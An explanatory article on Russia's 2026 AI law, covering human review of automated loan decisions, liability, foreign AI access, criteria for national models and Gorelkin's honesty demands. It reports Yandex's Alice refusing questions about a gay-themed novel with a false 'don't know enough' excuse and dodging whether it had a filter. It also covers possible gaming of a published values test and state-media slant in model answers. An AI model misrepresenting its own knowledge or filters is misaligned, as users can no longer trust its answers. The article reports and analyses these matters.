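The specialist would be less likely to simply repeat the program's decision if the bank had him reach his own view before seeing it. He would also need the data behind the score and the authority to approve the loan. The central bank could test reviewers with files that contain deliberate errors and count how many they catch. Counting overturned refusals would be less informative, since a low number could result from either careless reviewers or a good program. RT's account of the proposal mentions none of these measures, nor any supervisor or penalty.

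A reviewer must also be able to check the program's work. At a legal forum in St Petersburg in June 2026, an expert argued that AI only imitates a plausible answer, so in law a person must remain able to verify the result, according to the legal news agency RAPSI's *Результат работы ИИ должен оставаться проверяемым человеком* (2026). If nobody at the bank knows why the program gave the woman a low score, the specialist can assess her application again, but he can't tell whether the program made a mistake.

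### Who pays for a mistake

RT also reported that the Duma was considering a separate law on AI and civil law that would divide liability for errors between the employee, the organisation and the model's developer. The government had cut this subject from its own bill months earlier. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, an expert draft on the safe use of AI systems, published by mid-October, would also divide responsibility for errors and add requirements for AI developers and operators. Neither outlet connects the two proposals.

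The refused loan shows why such a division is difficult. The program may have been badly designed, which would be the developer's fault. The bank may have given it out-of-date information about the woman's debts, or the specialist may have ignored the payslips she sent. Often more than one of these will be true, and it is hard for her to find out which.

A review would usually help her more than a lawsuit because it is quicker and could get her the loan. In court she would have to prove that the refusal had cost her money, which is hard when a bank generally has no duty to lend. Liability rules are more useful to a patient who has had an unnecessary operation because of a program's mistake, since no review can undo the operation.

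How a law divided liability would also affect how well reviews worked. If specialists had to pay for their own mistakes, many would follow the program so they could blame it later. Making the bank liable would give it a reason to allow specialists enough time for each file. If the developer had to pay for most errors, the bank would have less reason to check the program.

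## Foreign AI services and Russian national models

Gorelkin has said far less about foreign AI services than about labels. He came closest to the subject in September 2026 at the Eastern Economic Forum, an annual business conference in Vladivostok. The reports of his remarks there do not mention ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. They include no call to ban foreign AI services or limit their use in state bodies, and no warning about Russians' data.

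Gorelkin told state television that models from all over the world compete partly on "cultural code", intentionally or not, Aleshin reported on 3 September. Russian politicians use the phrase for the values, references and habits that people in one country share. Gorelkin seems concerned that a foreign model will answer a Russian's questions from another country's point of view. He also linked the 2026 AI law to an accelerating global AI race.

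Boyarsky, the committee's chair, worries more about dependence. On 8 July he said that Western products might stop complying with Russian law or "slam the door", according to state television's site. He wanted as many citizens, organisations and state bodies as possible to use Russian models, so that the country would not become dependent on Western products again.

Gorelkin's silence about a ban doesn't mean he would oppose one, given his record on foreign ownership and foreign internet services.

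### No ban, but some uses reserved for Russian models

Osborn reported for Reuters on 20 March 2026 that Russia could ban or restrict Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini under a digital ministry draft from that month if they failed to follow its rules. According to Denuo, the final bill dropped the draft's ban on "cross-border" AI.

Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko said at the St Petersburg economic forum that the government was not considering any bans, including on foreign models, and wanted to stimulate demand for Russian ones, Life.ru reported on 8 June. He expected state bodies and critical infrastructure to use Russian products, but private companies could choose any technology, according to Ferra.ru. On 29 July, after Vladimir Putin signed the law, the United Russia deputy Yevgeny Revenko repeated that it did not forbid foreign platforms, RIA Novosti reported.

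These assurances are accurate, but the government can still reserve some uses for sovereign or national models, the two kinds of Russian model the law recognises. The bill's explanatory note mentions state information systems as one such use. The lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the eventual list of reserved uses may be longer and force more organisations to give up foreign models. A private hospital can't yet know whether the list will cover it.

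To qualify for the transition period to 2032, existing systems must use a model that already existed or was in operation on 1 March 2027, and they must process and store their data in Russia. For example, a regional ministry that sorts citizens' letters with a downloaded copy of a foreign model on its own servers can probably continue until 2032. It can't use the transition period if it sends the letters to a company's servers in California, because the data leave the country.

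Even organisations that can still use foreign models have to consider the personal data law. An employee who pastes a customer's details into a foreign chatbot may be making a cross-border transfer, which the company must report to the regulator, Roskomnadzor. Thotahewage and Tarasenko advise clients not to upload personal data to AI systems at all.

The Duma has not ruled out foreign models. In October 2026 the deputy Dmitry Shatunov was planning to test Russian and foreign models for analysing legislation, preparing briefing notes and handling letters from the public, according to the business site RB.RU. Handling letters is the most sensitive of these tasks, because people who write to a deputy often describe their health, debts or family.

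### Access from Russia

According to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, the American models ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already inaccessible from Russian internet addresses in April 2026, and people usually reached them through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

The American companies are trying to close such routes. Ivan Kopylov, a lead developer at the Russian firm MWS AI, said in July that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept updating their tools for detecting users from countries they do not serve. He said Anthropic looks for clues such as a computer's time zone. The companies also try to block intermediaries that pass Russians' requests through foreign accounts, and in future they might ask for a passport. He advised Russians not to depend on any single model, ПРАЙМ reported. His employer would gain if customers left its American rivals, but his advice is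 sensible for anyone who could lose an account without notice.

On 7 September ChatGPT's website stopped opening for users in Russia. Connections broke off before they reached OpenAI's servers, and access returned after several hours, according to BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026). That suggests a problem somewhere between the users and OpenAI, but it remains unknown whether someone blocked the traffic or a network failed. Users' complaints also imply that at least some people in Russia could open the site until then.

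Boyarsky's warning that Western companies might cut off access therefore describes something that has largely happened. It is a good argument for having Russian models, but a weaker one for a Russian ban, which would mostly affect people who have already found ways around the American ban.

### How a model becomes sovereign or national

For example, a company in Kazan that wants to sell a chatbot to state bodies could download Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and train it further on Russian texts. From March 2027 the company could apply for national status, which may bring government support and access to customers who can use only approved models.

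The company must first show that it counts as Russian, which means it is controlled by the Russian state, a region, a municipality, a Russian citizen with no other nationality, or an entity that one of these controls. A founder who also holds an Israeli passport would not qualify, even if she has lived in Russia all her life.

Denuo and Pepeliaev Group define control as more than 50% of the votes, while Thotahewage and Tarasenko define it as 50% or more of the capital. The difference would matter to a joint venture owned equally by a Russian and a Chinese partner. Under either definition, foreigners can hold a large minority stake, which is close to the compromise the government offered Gorelkin on his 2019 ownership bill.

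A national model may include foreign components, even another large model, if they carry an open-source licence. Denuo gives Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models that Russian businesses already build on. A company using one of these models would need to check the licence of the particular version it downloaded.

A Russian developer can't build a sovereign model from Qwen, because the developer must carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training and the initial parameter values. The Kazan company did not train Qwen and could not repeat what Alibaba did. To get sovereign status, it would have to train a model from scratch, at much greater cost.

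A Russian model built on Qwen may not qualify as national. According to Pepeliaev Group, the Russian developer must determine and modify the model's "essential characteristics", such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters. The government has yet to specify the exact list. Further training changes Qwen's parameters, but Alibaba chose its structure. If the government requires a Russian company to design the structure too, many models built on Qwen will not qualify, even though borrowing is permitted.

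The company must also process users' requests and store data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian legal entities. It could not pass requests on to Alibaba's servers in China. Renting space in a foreign-owned data centre in Moscow would not be enough either, although the personal data law might allow it.

Finally, sovereign and national models must pass a check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government will decide how the check works. Grigorenko said that models must fully conform to the law and these values, and that the government wanted to give Russian AI "its own color", Interfax reported.

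### Gorelkin's speech in Vladivostok

Gorelkin spoke about this check at the Eastern Economic Forum on 2 September 2026. He said a national model should fit Russia's cultural code and the shared outlook of its people, "even meme culture", and understand Russian humour well. He wanted a single transparent procedure for testing models against traditional values.

He also named intellectual honesty as one of the main criteria. He said Russian models should give honest, unambiguous answers on any subject, without rehearsed phrases or primitive restrictions, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported, citing TASS. Grigorenko made no such demand in his reported comments on values, so this is the most distinctive part of Gorelkin's position.

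Much of what he asked for is uncontroversial. A chatbot that mistakes a sarcastic complaint for praise is a bad product, and a Russian company has an obvious reason to fix it. Values and honesty also do not conflict on most questions. A model's advice to a son on caring for his elderly mother can reflect mercy and a strong family, both listed as values in the March 2026 draft, without containing anything false.

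They conflict when the law makes an answer dangerous. T-invariant reports that when a user asked Alice, Yandex's assistant, about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel about a gay romance, Alice would most likely refuse, saying it didn't "really know enough about it". Indirect questions could get a substantive answer, at least until a filter activated. Alice also avoided saying whether it had a filter.

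Gorelkin objects to rehearsed phrases like this, but Yandex has a reason for using one. The authorities keep adding people, organisations and books to their lists of what is forbidden or suspect, and a company can update a filter on the model's answers much faster than it can retrain the model. Removing the subject from the training data wouldn't make the model's answers honest either, because the model might fill the gap with plausible inventions.

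T-invariant considers a harder case involving the war in Ukraine, in which a Russian model calls a Russian soldier an "occupier". This could raise the question of whether the model's developer had "discredited" the armed forces. The March draft would have protected developers who had done everything they could to prevent unlawful answers. The government removed the draft's liability rules, apparently including this protection, so cautious developers may now filter answers even more.

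A model asked whether the soldier is an occupier could refuse to answer, which would fail Gorelkin's test. It could present the official view as the only one, which would be dishonest, or explain why most other governments call the territory occupied, which might fail the legal check. The best answer may be to say openly that Russian law restricts what the service can say about the war, though this falls short of the unambiguous answers Gorelkin wants on any subject.

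Developers can therefore provide what he is asking for on most subjects, but not on the most sensitive ones unless parliament changes the laws that make them sensitive. The reports of his speech do not mention any such change.

### Testing for values

A post on Linux.org.ru also pointed out a practical problem with the law, which requires someone to confirm that a model's parameters, a set of numbers, comply with spiritual and moral values. Testers can't judge this by inspecting the numbers, so in practice they will have to ask the model questions and grade its answers.

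Gorelkin's wish for a transparent procedure makes sense. If developers don't know what the testers want, they will probably block anything that might cause trouble. But if the government publishes all the questions, developers can train their models to recite approved answers, and the check will produce the rehearsed phrases he dislikes. The government could publish the grading rules and some examples while keeping the questions secret. It would also have to decide whether a model needs a new check each time its developer updates it.

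A bigger difficulty is that a model can be one-sided without any filter or rehearsed phrase. Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, discussed his team's Nature paper on this in an interview with The New Times on 23 September 2026. The team found that text from Chinese state media had entered the training data of Western models, including ChatGPT and Claude. As a result, these models gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. Tucker said there was no evidence that China had planned this.

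The study's main case was China, but text from Russian state media could well have a similar effect on answers in Russian. A model trained mostly on what Russian outlets may legally publish about the war would need few filters. It would answer fluently and without evasion, but mostly repeat the official account. It could pass the values check. It could also appear to meet Gorelkin's standard, because his examples of dishonesty are all things a user would notice.

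Adopting a Chinese model adds another country's slant. When Tucker's team compared DeepSeek with ChatGPT, DeepSeek was much more positive about China and North Korea, and to some extent about Russia. An early version of DeepSeek gave a firm denial when asked whether China's parliament was a puppet body, while ChatGPT's answer was that people often describe it that way. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, Välisluureamet, likewise complained in *Hiina tehisaru moonutab maailmapilti* (2026) that DeepSeek's answers left out important information about Estonian security and included Chinese propaganda. The service is not a neutral judge of China, but its complaint is consistent with Tucker's findings.

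DeepSeek's friendlier portrayal of Russia might make the values check easier for a Russian developer to pass. Its portrayal of China is harder to reconcile with Gorelkin's hope that national models will reflect a Russian outlook, and a check limited to questions about Russia would miss it. Testers could find some of these slants by asking a model the same question in Russian, Chinese and English and comparing the answers.
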